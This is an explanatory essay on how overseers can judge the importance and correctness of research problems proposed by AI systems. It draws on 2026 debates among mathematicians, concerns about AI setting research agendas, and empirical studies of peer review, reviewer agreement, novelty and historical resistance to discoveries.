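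AI systems' reports may leave out what an overseer most needs to judge a question's importance, which is the further research an answer would lead to. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* compared AI accounts of results on 11 mathematical problems with 58 papers in which people had worked on the same problems. The AI accounts put more emphasis on settling the problem and on links between fields, but much less on questions for further research, where they scored 1.09 standard deviations below the human papers. These scores came from classifiers trained on patterns of words, so they measure how people and AI systems present research, not how fruitful it turns out to be. An overseer can easily get the missing information by asking the system which questions a positive answer would open and who would want to work on them, and then asking those people.

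### Whether people find importance or assign it

All of this assumes that a question's importance is a matter of fact, which an overseer could get right or wrong. During 2026 many mathematicians argued that people at least partly decide how important a question is.

Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that for a long time, anyone who proved a difficult theorem mostly didn't have to justify its significance separately. That is no longer true now that machines can produce valid proofs in bulk. Logic can't show which theorems are significant, because all true theorems are equally true, and most have no direct practical use. Their significance therefore comes from the value that people assign to them. AI can help to explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". Braverman calls this point categorical, so a more capable AI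 would not change it.

*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes two models of mathematical progress that differ on whether an unposed problem can count. On the checklist model, mathematics advances mainly when somebody proves an item on a list of major problems, so an unposed problem counts for nothing. On the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended, and people keep negotiating what counts as progress in light of their purposes. An unposed problem can count on this model, but only after people have taken part in that negotiation.

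Terence Tao thinks mathematicians value problems largely for the work they provoke. In September, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that anyone can produce unlimited open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi. Most deserve no attention, because they are unlikely to reveal insights or connections, or because they are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from the attempt. Two days later, Tao added that an AI system can now reach the stated goal while people lose the lessons, collaborations and new goals they would have gained by a slower route.

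That week Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. Famous problems served as landmarks because, until recently, solving one was a sure sign of new ideas, which others would discuss, simplify and eventually teach. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage the conditions that give rise to new ideas.

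Tao also holds that identifying promising problems is now the scarce resource, so a system that proposed good ones would supply what mathematicians most lack. But if the system delivers the question and the complete answer together, nobody learns anything by working on the problem. An overseer who accepts Tao's view might therefore prefer to receive the question first and the solution later.

In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." That may be a fair complaint about how a company should treat a profession, but it is a poor test of importance, because it would count equally against any discovery that nobody asked for.

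Others think people can assess a question's importance whoever proposes it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees with the medallists that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but adds that mathematicians routinely build on theorems they haven't fully digested. Nguyen argues that if mathematics is also valuable for discovering what is true, mathematicians should welcome useful truths from a machine. Nguyen compares this with finding longitude, once a celebrated scientific challenge and now a routine service that nobody regrets having.

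The mathematician Craig Larson suggests in *Craig Larson's Email to Jeremy Avigad* (2022) that linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources, might be the most important mathematics of the twentieth century because every big company uses it. Specialists in the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking several areas of pure mathematics, may find it uninteresting, but people will still want answers. On this view, an overseer can judge a result's importance by who uses it, without asking the specialists what they value.

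An overseer can examine reach and unification in a similar way, using Yang and colleagues' tests of transfer and compression. Some evidence suggests that such measures agree. In a 2024 Quanta Magazine interview, *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?*, Tao observed that different ways of doing mathematics tend to converge in practice. If people with different tastes value the same results, they are probably responding to something in the results. Tao added that this convergence happens only when a subject is healthy, and agreed that mathematics has to stay grounded.

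Braverman writes that if somebody invented alchemy at noon and the price of gold collapsed by dinner, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating. That is right about the price, but gold would still conduct electricity and resist corrosion, and anyone could measure both. Braverman is persuasive about the part of a theorem's value that resembles a price, such as the prestige of having proved something hard. A theorem's reach and use are more like conductivity. People have to decide that they want to conduct electricity, but once they have, gold's suitability is a matter of fact.

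The dispute therefore matters less to the hospital than to pure mathematics. The managers have already decided that they want fewer patients to return, and they can find out whether the rota helps. For a theorem with no outside use, there is no such aim to judge it against. An AI system that proposes one can offer evidence that the theorem connects several fields, but mathematicians have to decide how much they care about the connection.

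Even in the hospital, aims and facts aren't perfectly separate. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so nobody can just ask for answers and leave the explanations to someone else. Managers who had never understood how handovers go wrong might not know to want better ones.

Overseers also have to decide whose values count. M. Levent Doğan, in the other reply that Proofs and Prompts published, agrees with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that its institutions have long rewarded people for the number of papers they produce. Judging importance by what universities pay for would therefore give a different answer from judging it by the declaration. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) suggests closing this gap by giving academic credit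 for a "motivated explanation", as mathematicians have done for a new proof. An overseer could similarly ask the system to explain how someone might have come to want its question answered. If the explanation makes sense only to a reader who already accepts the new framing, the overseer has learned little about the question's importance.

### When AI systems set the agenda

So far the overseer has been judging one proposal, but if systems make such proposals regularly, they start to influence what everyone studies. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026), the philosopher Donal Khosrowi raises four concerns about systems that predict discoveries or recommend research topics.

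First and most important, a recommendation can make itself come true. If an economic model predicts that a bank will run short of money, customers may withdraw their savings and cause the shortage. Similarly, a system that names a promising topic can draw researchers to it, or put them off if they expect a crowd. Developers usually test such systems on past publications, which the predictions could not have influenced. Once researchers start following the recommendations, a high accuracy score may mean that the system recognises good research or only that people do what it suggests.

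Khosrowi distinguishes five effects a system might have on researchers. It might speed up discoveries they would have made anyway, lead them to worthwhile work they would have missed, or keep them from worthless projects. It might also lead them into worthless projects, or away from worthwhile work they would otherwise have done. To tell these effects apart, an overseer needs to know what researchers would have done without the system's recommendations, which ordinary records don't show. Khosrowi thinks finding out will require careful experiments at the least. For instance, a funder could give the recommendations to a random half of its research groups and compare what each half achieves.

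Suppose the hospital's system recommended that every hospital in the country study handovers. Three years later there might be conferences on handovers, and the developers could announce that their system had predicted the trend, even if handovers had no effect on readmissions. An overseer should therefore give no credit for popularity, including citation counts, that the recommendation itself may have caused. Readmission rates on wards that try the new rota are better evidence, since a recommendation alone is unlikely to keep patients well.

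The second concern is that whether researchers will connect two ideas depends on funding, fashion and who knows whom, as well as on the ideas. A system that predicts the connection accurately has learned the influence of all of these. Khosrowi warns against inferring "researchers should study this" from "researchers will probably study this". It would be just as mistaken to recommend a topic merely because nobody would otherwise study it.

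Khosrowi's third concern is that the systems may recombine familiar ideas well but seldom find new ways to conceive of a problem, and that research may become more uniform if everyone consults the same few systems. Khosrowi supports the doubt about new ideas mostly with criticisms of earlier systems built for narrower tasks, which are weak evidence about what the systems of late 2026 can do. The worry about uniformity applies even to very good systems, because they can also give everyone the same advice.

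The fourth concern is that choosing what to study involves social, moral and political values. Khosrowi argues that people often discover what they value only as the research proceeds, which makes it hard to set the values first and let the system find questions that serve them. Machine learning researchers, for example, took up many questions about fairness only after their own work had raised them. Khosrowi takes no position on a stricter view, close to Braverman's, that a discovery is significant only if people played the right part in deciding that it is.

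*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that AI draws research towards whatever people can measure. It calls this the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure and end up assuming that the rest is unimportant. AI methods need numerical signals to optimise and often large amounts of tidy data, which favours problems that have both. In the search for better battery materials, a system can propose candidates with almost any property someone specifies, but somebody still has to judge whether the bottleneck is a material's ability to conduct ions or a factory's ability to make it.

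As evidence, Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively. The fall is modest. The scientists were mostly using AI as a tool on their own questions, so the analysis doesn't show what happens when AI systems choose the questions.

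The hospital's electronic records show every change of responsible doctor, with the time, but not whether anyone explained to patients, in words they understood, how to take their medicines at home. A system that searches the records can propose changes of doctor as a cause of readmission but will probably never propose poor explanations, even if they matter more. The managers should ask both the system and the nurses what the records leave out.

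### Where two overseers would differ

Suppose the hospital's manager and the head of a national research fund read the proposal. Both accept the matched figures and the 10% chance that the rota will work.

The manager is responsible for one network, and expects the rota to prevent 20 returns and the telephone calls to prevent 30. The head of the fund thinks that four other networks of the same size would copy a successful rota, so a success would prevent 1,000 returns instead of 200, and the expected gain would rise from 20 to 100. The other networks already run good telephone services, so the expected gain from the calls stays at 30. The manager is therefore right to choose the calls, and the head of the fund is right to choose the rota.

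They could also disagree about what to count. If the new rota means longer shifts, one might count the doctors' tiredness against it, while the other considers shifts the doctors' own concern. One might value an explanation of why patients return, even if no hospital could act on it. Weinberg would call that scientific merit, but a manager with a fixed budget may feel unable to pay for it.

It helps if the head of the fund and the manager write down the chance, the gain and the cost separately, because evidence can settle only some of their differences. If patients admitted just before the junior doctors change wards turn out to be no more likely to return, both should lower their estimates of the chance of success. The head of the fund would give up on the rota if the chance fell below 3%, and the manager would take it up only if the chance rose above 15%. Between those figures they would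 still disagree, and more evidence about the chance would not help, because they are counting different patients.

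## Choose reviewers and set their rules

The hospital's manager and the head of the research fund can estimate the rota's chance of success and its gain, but both would want advice from people who know more about rotas and readmissions. Whom they ask and how they combine the answers may decide the outcome. The best evidence on this comes from peer review, in which scientists judge each other's grant proposals and papers. Nearly all of those proposals and papers had human authors and belonged to recognised fields, so overseers should apply the findings to an AI system's unposed problem with some caution.

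### Novel proposals and novel papers

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues turned part of a grant competition at an American medical school into an experiment. They recruited 142 researchers to judge 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or what other reviewers thought.

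Reviewers whose publications were closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so the closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think most readers can see a proposal's merits, while specialists also see what could go wrong.

The most novel fifth of the proposals also received lower scores, although a little novelty raised scores. This finding is less secure because nobody can assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for other differences between proposals, and they could do that for only 689 of their 2,130 reviews. They also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. They did find evidence against the common suspicion that reviewers protect their own territory, because reviewers weren't especially hard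 on novel proposals close to their own work.

Journals, by contrast, seem to favor novel work. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The journals accepted 32% of them overall, and accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Reviewers' recommendations hardly varied with novelty, and editors accounted for much of the difference. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, the gap in acceptance was 7 points, and at the biology journal *Cell* it was 18 points.

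Across the 49 journals, editors also accepted papers with the most conventional core about 20 percentage points more often than those with the least conventional core. A paper can score high on both novelty and conventionality if it adds one unusual combination of sources to an otherwise familiar set.

This study's main weakness is that it leaves out many rejected manuscripts. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly measured novelty from the published version of a paper, so they had to exclude manuscripts they couldn't trace to a later publication, including about half of those that *Cell* rejected. If very novel papers were especially likely to be untraceable after rejection, the study would make journals look more open to novelty than they are. Even novel papers that get published may be delayed, since Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) reports, from some 700,000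 publications, that journals take longer to handle them.

Still, both findings can be right. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom in which reviewers are unbiased and like to be surprised. An idea can change reviewers' minds only if they doubt it at first. A grant applicant has no results to overcome that doubt, so reviewers turn the idea down. When they read a finished paper, the results can persuade them, and then the surprise counts in the paper's favour.

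On this account, overseers can help a novel proposal most by getting some results before they convene a review panel. The hospital's managers could use existing records to run the test based on the date when junior doctors change wards. Reviewers who doubt that handovers matter would then have results to consider as well as the AI system's argument.

### What the top journals missed

Reviewers can fail to recognise the best work even when it has results. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published 62 of them, and other journals later published 757 more. The three had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

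But the journals accepted very few papers of any kind. A lottery that picked 62 of the 819 published papers would have missed all 14 about one time in three. The result therefore shows only that the journals did no better than luck at picking out outstanding papers, not that they were biased against them. They were better at judging the other papers, since papers with more favourable reviews generally gained more citations. The editor of the *British Medical Journal* also pointed out that a good paper may be outside a journal's clinical focus.

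*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* gives a more favourable picture of gatekeeping. Papers that one journal had rejected received, on average, only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Rejection itself could have caused some of that gap, for instance by delaying the papers, but the gap would be hard to explain if journals rejected papers at random.

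### What counts as novel

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted the citations that about 660,000 research articles from 2001 received over 15 years. Compared with papers that had no novelty by the study's measure, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field, but also 15% higher odds of being among the least-cited tenth rather than in the middle.

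For the first few years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only from the fourth year. Their odds of being highly cited by other fields were 95% higher, but they had no significant advantage in their own field even after 15 years. An overseer who judged these papers by their first two years of citations, or only by their reception in their own field, would have undervalued many of them.

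Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers appeared in less prominent journals than comparable papers did, and took this as a sign that leading journals resist them. Teplitskiy and colleagues found the opposite. The results may differ partly because Wang and colleagues saw only published papers, so they couldn't tell whether the leading journals had rejected the novel ones or never received them. The studies also define novelty differently.

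| Study | What makes a work novel | Groups compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Subject keywords that no earlier paper combined | Grant proposals, by share of new combinations | Lower scores for the most novel fifth |
| Wang and colleagues | Citing two journals that no earlier paper cited together, with more credit if their fields are far apart | The top 1% of published papers in each field, against papers with no new pair | Less prominent journals, but more citations in the long run |
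| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Citing journals that papers seldom cite together | The top and bottom fifths of submitted papers | More acceptances for the top fifth |

89% of papers have no novelty by Wang and colleagues' measure. Teplitskiy and colleagues rank every paper, so their top fifth must include many that Wang and colleagues would score as having no novelty. Journals might welcome moderately unusual papers but resist the most extreme 1%. The choice of measure can even reverse a result. Wang and colleagues report that Pierre Azoulay and others measured unusual keyword combinations and found that papers with more of them were cited more widely but less often.

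These measures can also depend on small accidents. Wang and colleagues illustrate their measure with a 2004 paper on a microscope that slices brain tissue as it takes pictures. The paper cites 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, and all nine include *Nature Materials*. If the paper hadn't cited that journal, it would have scored zero instead of ranking among the most novel in its field.

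None of the three measures detects a change of question. Researchers have surely written about handovers and readmissions in the same paper before, so the rota proposal would probably look conventional on all three, even though it replaces the problem the hospital set. The studies show how reviewers treat unusual material, but they give only indirect evidence of how reviewers treat somebody who tells them they asked the wrong question, which probably meets more resistance.

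### Whether scores predict results

In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether reviewers' scores carry any information beyond an applicant's reputation. They examined 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared applicants with similar publications, careers and institutions, whose proposals the same committee had judged in the same year. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints their study with notes.

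A reviewer score one standard deviation worse predicted 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents, 19% fewer papers among the 1% most cited and 22% fewer among the top 0.1%. The last figure counts against the claim that reviewers favour only safe work.

Li and Agha could study only funded grants, so they couldn't observe what the rejected applicants would have achieved. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that a later reanalysis found the scores predicted output only among the best 2%. Among all grants with scores in the best 20%, using scores to pick the more productive of two grants would succeed about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. NIH's funding cutoff usually falls in that range, at 10% to 20%.

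About 1% of the grants had poor scores but NIH staff funded them anyway, and these did better than their scores predicted. Like the editors in Teplitskiy and colleagues' study, the staff seem to have improved the selection by occasionally overruling the reviewers. They might not do as well if they overruled reviewers often, because they presumably made these exceptions only when they had a strong reason.

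### How far reviewers agree

A panel's score can't be a good guide to a proposal if it depends mostly on who read it. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 43 reviewers judged the same 25 applications under conditions that copied NIH's. The reviewers showed no agreement about quality in either their scores or their written critiques, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Part of the trouble is that reviewers use the scale differently. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that individual reviewers scored consistently, but differed from one another in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

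All 25 applications were fairly strong, and reviewers find it harder to agree on how to rank similar applications. But in another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded, and their agreement was still low.

The largest recent study is Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, which uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They report reliability, which here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. For a single reviewer it was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer, the reliability of the average of *k* independent reviewers is

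*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With three reviewers, this gives a reliability of 0.40 at the least reliable funder and 0.55 at the most reliable. Researchers often treat 0.75 as good, but reaching it would take 14 reviewers at the first funder and eight at the second. Few overseers can recruit that many for every proposal. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* suggests a compromise of at least three, and says more than two reviewers help most with contentious or risky applications.

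Overseers shouldn't assume that reviews are reliable because the scores are close. At the least reliable of the Norwegian funders, reviewers of the same application gave the closest scores, differing from its average by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. But scores also varied little between applications, so even half a point could change their order.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested its decisions by sending a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on about 26% of the papers. One committee rejected about 57% of the papers that the other accepted, whereas a lottery with the same acceptance rate would have rejected 77.5%. In 2021, when the conference was several times larger, the committees disagreed on 23%, and repeating the process would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The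 decisions were better than a lottery in both years, but by less than most authors would hope.

Reviewers find it easier to agree on what is bad. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the best. Chance explains some of this gap, since two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same one. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, found better evidence when they looked at citations seven years later. Rejected papers with higher scores had gained more citations than those with lower scores, but scores did not predict citations among accepted papers.

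An overseer can therefore trust a panel more when it finds a proposal seriously flawed than when it ranks one decent proposal above another. If the hospital's panel gives the rota 6.1 and the telephone calls 6.4, the managers should treat them as tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as which is cheaper to test.

### Near or distant experts

Near experts can judge better than distant reviewers whether a proposal could work. In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, the closest experts would have moved a typical proposal more than 30 places in the ranking of 150, and their judgments seemed especially informative about the best proposals. Distant reviewers may all miss the same fault, and averaging their judgments can't reveal it.

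Near experts, however, work within the framing that an unposed problem may challenge. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers win recognition mainly from other fields, which is a reason to ask people in those fields. Expecting experts to settle a dispute by agreeing is also a mistake. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that hand-picked specialists would disagree less than general panel members, but found that they disagreed about 15% more. Reviewers responsible for a detailed assessment disagreed about 6% less, so giving reviewers more time may help slightly.

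When nobody posed the problem, somebody also has to decide which experts count as close to it. The analysts who forecast readmissions are close to the question the hospital asked, and the staff who plan rotas are close to the one the AI system proposed. The managers should include both. They could ask the rota planners whether the new schedule is feasible and the analysts whether the matched comparison is sound, then ask a pharmacist and a manager from another hospital how much they would gain from knowing the answer. This follows Weinberg's advice to look for scientific merit in neighbouring fields, and it gives the closest experts the questions they can answer best.

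The managers shouldn't compare a near expert's score for the rota with a distant expert's score for the telephone calls, because a one-point difference might reflect only the reviewers' distance from the proposals. Reviewers also differ in severity. In Boudreau and colleagues' data, differences between reviewers explained 19% of the variation in scores, and differences between proposals explained only 26%. The simplest remedy is for every reviewer to score both proposals, so that a harsh reviewer is harsh to each. This doesn't completely remove the effect of distance, since a rota planner is closer to one proposal than the other, and the managers should remember that when they read the planner's scores.

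### An average or a champion

Most funders average their reviewers' scores. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* reports that an NIH application's final score is the mean of the panel members' overall scores, multiplied by ten. Averaging cancels some random error, which is useful when a single reviewer is as unreliable as the Norwegian figures suggest. But it favours proposals that nobody minds over proposals that some reviewers love and others think misguided.

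Suppose four reviewers give the rota 9, 8, 3 and 2, and all give the telephone calls 6. The calls win on average, 6 to 5.5. Under a champion rule, which lets one convinced reviewer select a proposal even if the other reviewers disagree, the rota would win.

A champion rule would find good proposals that averaging misses if disagreement among reviewers were a sign of hidden promise. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* tested whether disagreement predicted citations for 227 funded biomedical applications, with a median of ten reviewers each. Applications with better average scores led to more citations, but disagreement made no difference. This is evidence against treating disagreement as a good sign in itself. It is weaker evidence about champion rules, because the funder had chosen all 227 by their average scores, from more than 2,000 applications,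 so the sample would rarely have included a proposal that one reviewer loved and the rest rejected.

Under a champion rule, a poor proposal is also more likely to pass by luck as the panel grows. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about a poor proposal, a panel of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one enthusiast. An overseer can limit this by restricting how often each reviewer can champion a proposal. The Villum Foundation in Denmark, for example, has let reviewers in one of its programmes use a "golden ticket" to back a single application whatever the others think.

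Averaging reviewers' scores seems the better default for large commitments, where accepting a bad proposal could do serious harm. Letting one reviewer champion a proposal suits small tests, where the overseer can lose little and may learn something the sceptics couldn't have known. The managers might accept one reviewer's support for the rota as enough to approve three weeks' work on existing records, but require much wider support before changing the shifts of several hundred doctors. They should also ask the champion to write down what result would change their mind.

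### Separate scores for correctness and importance

An overall score doesn't show why a reviewer is unenthusiastic. Suppose one proposal earns 8 for correctness and 3 for importance, and another earns 3 for correctness and 8 for importance. Both average 5.5, but the overseer has little reason to work further on the first, while the second may deserve a better test or a repaired argument.

NIH long asked reviewers to score five criteria, including significance, innovation and approach, before giving an overall score. *What ails the NIH peer review study sections* (Marian, 2023) describes NIH's plan to group these under three headings. Reviewers would give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility, while the applicants' expertise and resources would get no score of their own. NIH adopted a version of this plan in 2025, but reviewers still give one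 overall score, and each decides how to weigh the parts.

The case for keeping the correctness and importance scores separate to the end is stronger when nobody posed the problem. Reviewers have no agreed question to help them judge importance, so a persuasive statistical result can make the question seem more valuable than it is, and a reviewer who finds the question odd may look harder for errors. Different people can also give the two scores. If a proof checker or a held-out test has already settled part of the correctness question, the overseer can tell the importance reviewers to assume the claim is true and consider only what would follow from it.

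Splitting the scores assumes that reviewers can judge importance without knowing how solid the result is. Sometimes they can't, because a small effect may matter only if it is certain. Splitting is also unlikely to make reviewers agree much more. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and more structured forms, but they expect only incremental improvements, because most of the disagreement they measured came from neither the reviewers' stable habits nor the type of programme.

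### Score first, then discuss

*An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* describes how NIH panels score applications. Three or more members write critiques and give preliminary scores before the panel meets, then the whole panel discusses the application and votes. The discussion is supposed to correct mistakes, but although it certainly brings reviewers closer to agreement, their agreement doesn't show that mistakes were corrected.

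Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05, no better than chance. Pier et al. (2017) looked for part of the cause in the meetings, where members discuss what a given score should mean. A panel can settle on its own scoring standard this way without learning anything about the proposal.

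Discussion may also make panels more cautious. In two field experiments by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2022), 369 evaluators scored 97 research projects. The researchers then showed them higher or lower scores, which the evaluators believed came from other reviewers, and let them change their own. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Those who saw lower scores also focused more on finding weaknesses.

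Some of this pull may be reasonable. A warning may deserve more weight than praise, because one serious flaw can make a proposal fail, while no single merit can guarantee its success. But the evaluators in these experiments were responding to numbers, and a reviewer can't tell from a low number whether somebody found an error or merely disliked the topic.

The hospital's managers can keep most of the benefit of discussion with a simple procedure:

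1. Each reviewer scores both proposals alone and writes down the main reason for each score.
2. The chair circulates the factual claims behind those reasons, without the scores or the names.
3. The panel discusses whether the claims are true.
4. Reviewers may then change their scores, but they must say which claim persuaded them.
5. The managers keep both sets of scores.

Suppose a rota planner points out that the proposed schedule would break the legal limit on working hours. Everyone should lower their score for feasibility. But if four scores fall and nobody can name a new fact, the managers should rely more on the original scores.

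### Whether to hide that the author is an AI system

Authors' names influence reviewers' judgments. At a computer science conference in 2017, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin assigned each paper two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors and from top universities and companies. Knowing that an AI system wrote a proposal may also influence reviewers. Some may dismiss the proposal, and others may assume that a powerful model must be right.

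Hiding the source would remove that effect, but it wouldn't stop reviewers from marking down novel work. In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals and still gave the most novel ones lower scores.

There is also a good reason to reveal it, because people checking correctness need to know how the result came about. An AI system may have tried hundreds of definitions before finding one that gave a striking figure, or may have cited a paper that doesn't exist, and reviewers who assume a human author may not look for such things. The author matters much less for judging importance, since a new rota that would mean fewer patients return is just as valuable whoever suggested it.

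The overseer can tell the correctness reviewers everything, including the system's instructions and the number of attempts it made, but withhold the source from the importance reviewers until they have given their first scores. To avoid deceiving anyone, the overseer should say beforehand that some proposals may come from AI systems. Withholding the source works better if the panel also receives proposals from people, rewritten to the same length and format, because reviewers may otherwise recognise a model's prose. After the first scores, the overseer can reveal the source and let reviewers revise their scores. If the rota's importance score then drops from 7 to 4 and nobody can say what has changed about the patients, the managers should keep the original score.

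## Estimate how often experts wrongly reject new ideas

Suppose the hospital's panel rejects the rota proposal. The managers may remember that geologists once rejected continental drift, and wonder whether to overrule the panel. It would help to know how often experts reject proposals that are right and important (false rejections) and how often they accept ones that aren't (false acceptances). There are famous historical examples of both errors, but they don't show how common either one is.

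### Why experts resist

In *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Bernard Barber complained that scholars had studied religious and ideological opposition to science but had paid little attention to opposition from scientists. According to Barber, scientists may resist a discovery that contradicts a theory they hold or relies on a method they distrust, as when Gregor Mendel brought mathematics into botany. They may also discount an author who has low standing or comes from another specialty, and older scientists may resist younger ones. Barber thought some resistance was probably inevitable, but he did not conclude that scientists resist more discoveries than they accept.

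Most of these sources have nothing to do with whether the new idea is true. A biologist who distrusts outsiders will reject their mistakes as well as their discoveries, so a reviewer's bad motive is not evidence that the proposal is right.

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent, in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), offered an explanation that blames nobody. A discovery is premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. Stent's main example is Oswald Avery's 1944 evidence that genes consist of DNA. Biologists widely believed that DNA repeated the same four units in a regular sequence, so they couldn't see how it could carry information. Geneticists knew of Avery's work but could do little with it. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave it more than a passing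 mention. By then Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase published further evidence for DNA in 1952, opinion changed almost at once.

Stent also applied the test to claims current in 1972, including some psychologists' reports that an untrained animal could acquire a memory if injected with extracts from a trained one. Few neurophysiologists tried to check this, and Stent thought they had no reason to, because they couldn't have connected even a true result to anything they knew about the brain. The claim never won acceptance. Avery's true discovery and this false claim were both premature by Stent's test, so an overseer can use the test to explain why experts ignore an idea but not to judge whether the idea is right.

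The chemist Michael Polanyi suffered from this attitude and still defended it. During the First World War, he published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, with strong experimental support. Leading chemists thought it ridiculous because it seemed to conflict with new discoveries about electrical forces in matter. Quantum mechanics removed the conflict in the 1930s. Polanyi still held that scientists must presume that evidence against the accepted view is wrong. He argued that cranks and bunglers would otherwise swamp the journals, in passages that Hook quotes with approval in *Scientific Dissent* (2021).

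Ernest Hook had earlier edited a volume of responses to Stent, *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (2002), whose contributors did not agree about the concept. One objection is that accepted knowledge differs between fields. The sociologist Elihu Gerson argued in the volume that a discovery is premature when separate groups of specialists have failed to connect on it. The reception of Avery's work fits this description. As Hook recounts, other microbiologists soon repeated the experiment in more species, while protein chemists suspected that traces of protein had caused the effect. Most geneticists lacked the biochemistry to judge the dispute.

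The rota proposal could face the same problem. It may be one step from what rota planners know but many steps from what the forecasting analysts know. Hook advises anyone with a premature idea to connect it to accepted knowledge, and the managers can ask the AI system to do that, one checkable step at a time.

*Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) shows that objections to new work also vary in kind. Campanario collected accounts by 19 scientists who met scepticism about work that later won them a Nobel Prize, and by 24 who had trouble getting such work published in journals. Some referees doubted the work's importance, including one who found the first paper on the scanning tunnelling microscope "not interesting enough". Others objected to its concepts. All three referees of a paper by Thomas Cech criticised it for describing RNA in terms that biologists reserved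 for enzymes. In 1937 *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's report on the citric acid cycle, a central process in metabolism, because the journal already had enough letters to fill seven or eight weeks. One rejection was sound, because a referee had found mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect.

In 1980 NIH rejected Mario Capecchi's plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, on the grounds that new DNA would almost never find its matching sequence. By 1984 Capecchi had good evidence that it could, and he applied again to the same panel. The panel had changed its mind, and its critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

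### Four ideas that won in the end

In January 1831 Évariste Galois, aged 19, sent the Paris Academy of Sciences a memoir on how to tell which polynomial equations can be solved by a formula that uses only arithmetic and roots. The referees, Siméon Denis Poisson and Sylvestre Lacroix, reported in July that they had tried hard to follow the proof but found it neither clear nor developed enough for them to judge whether it was correct. They suggested waiting for a fuller account.

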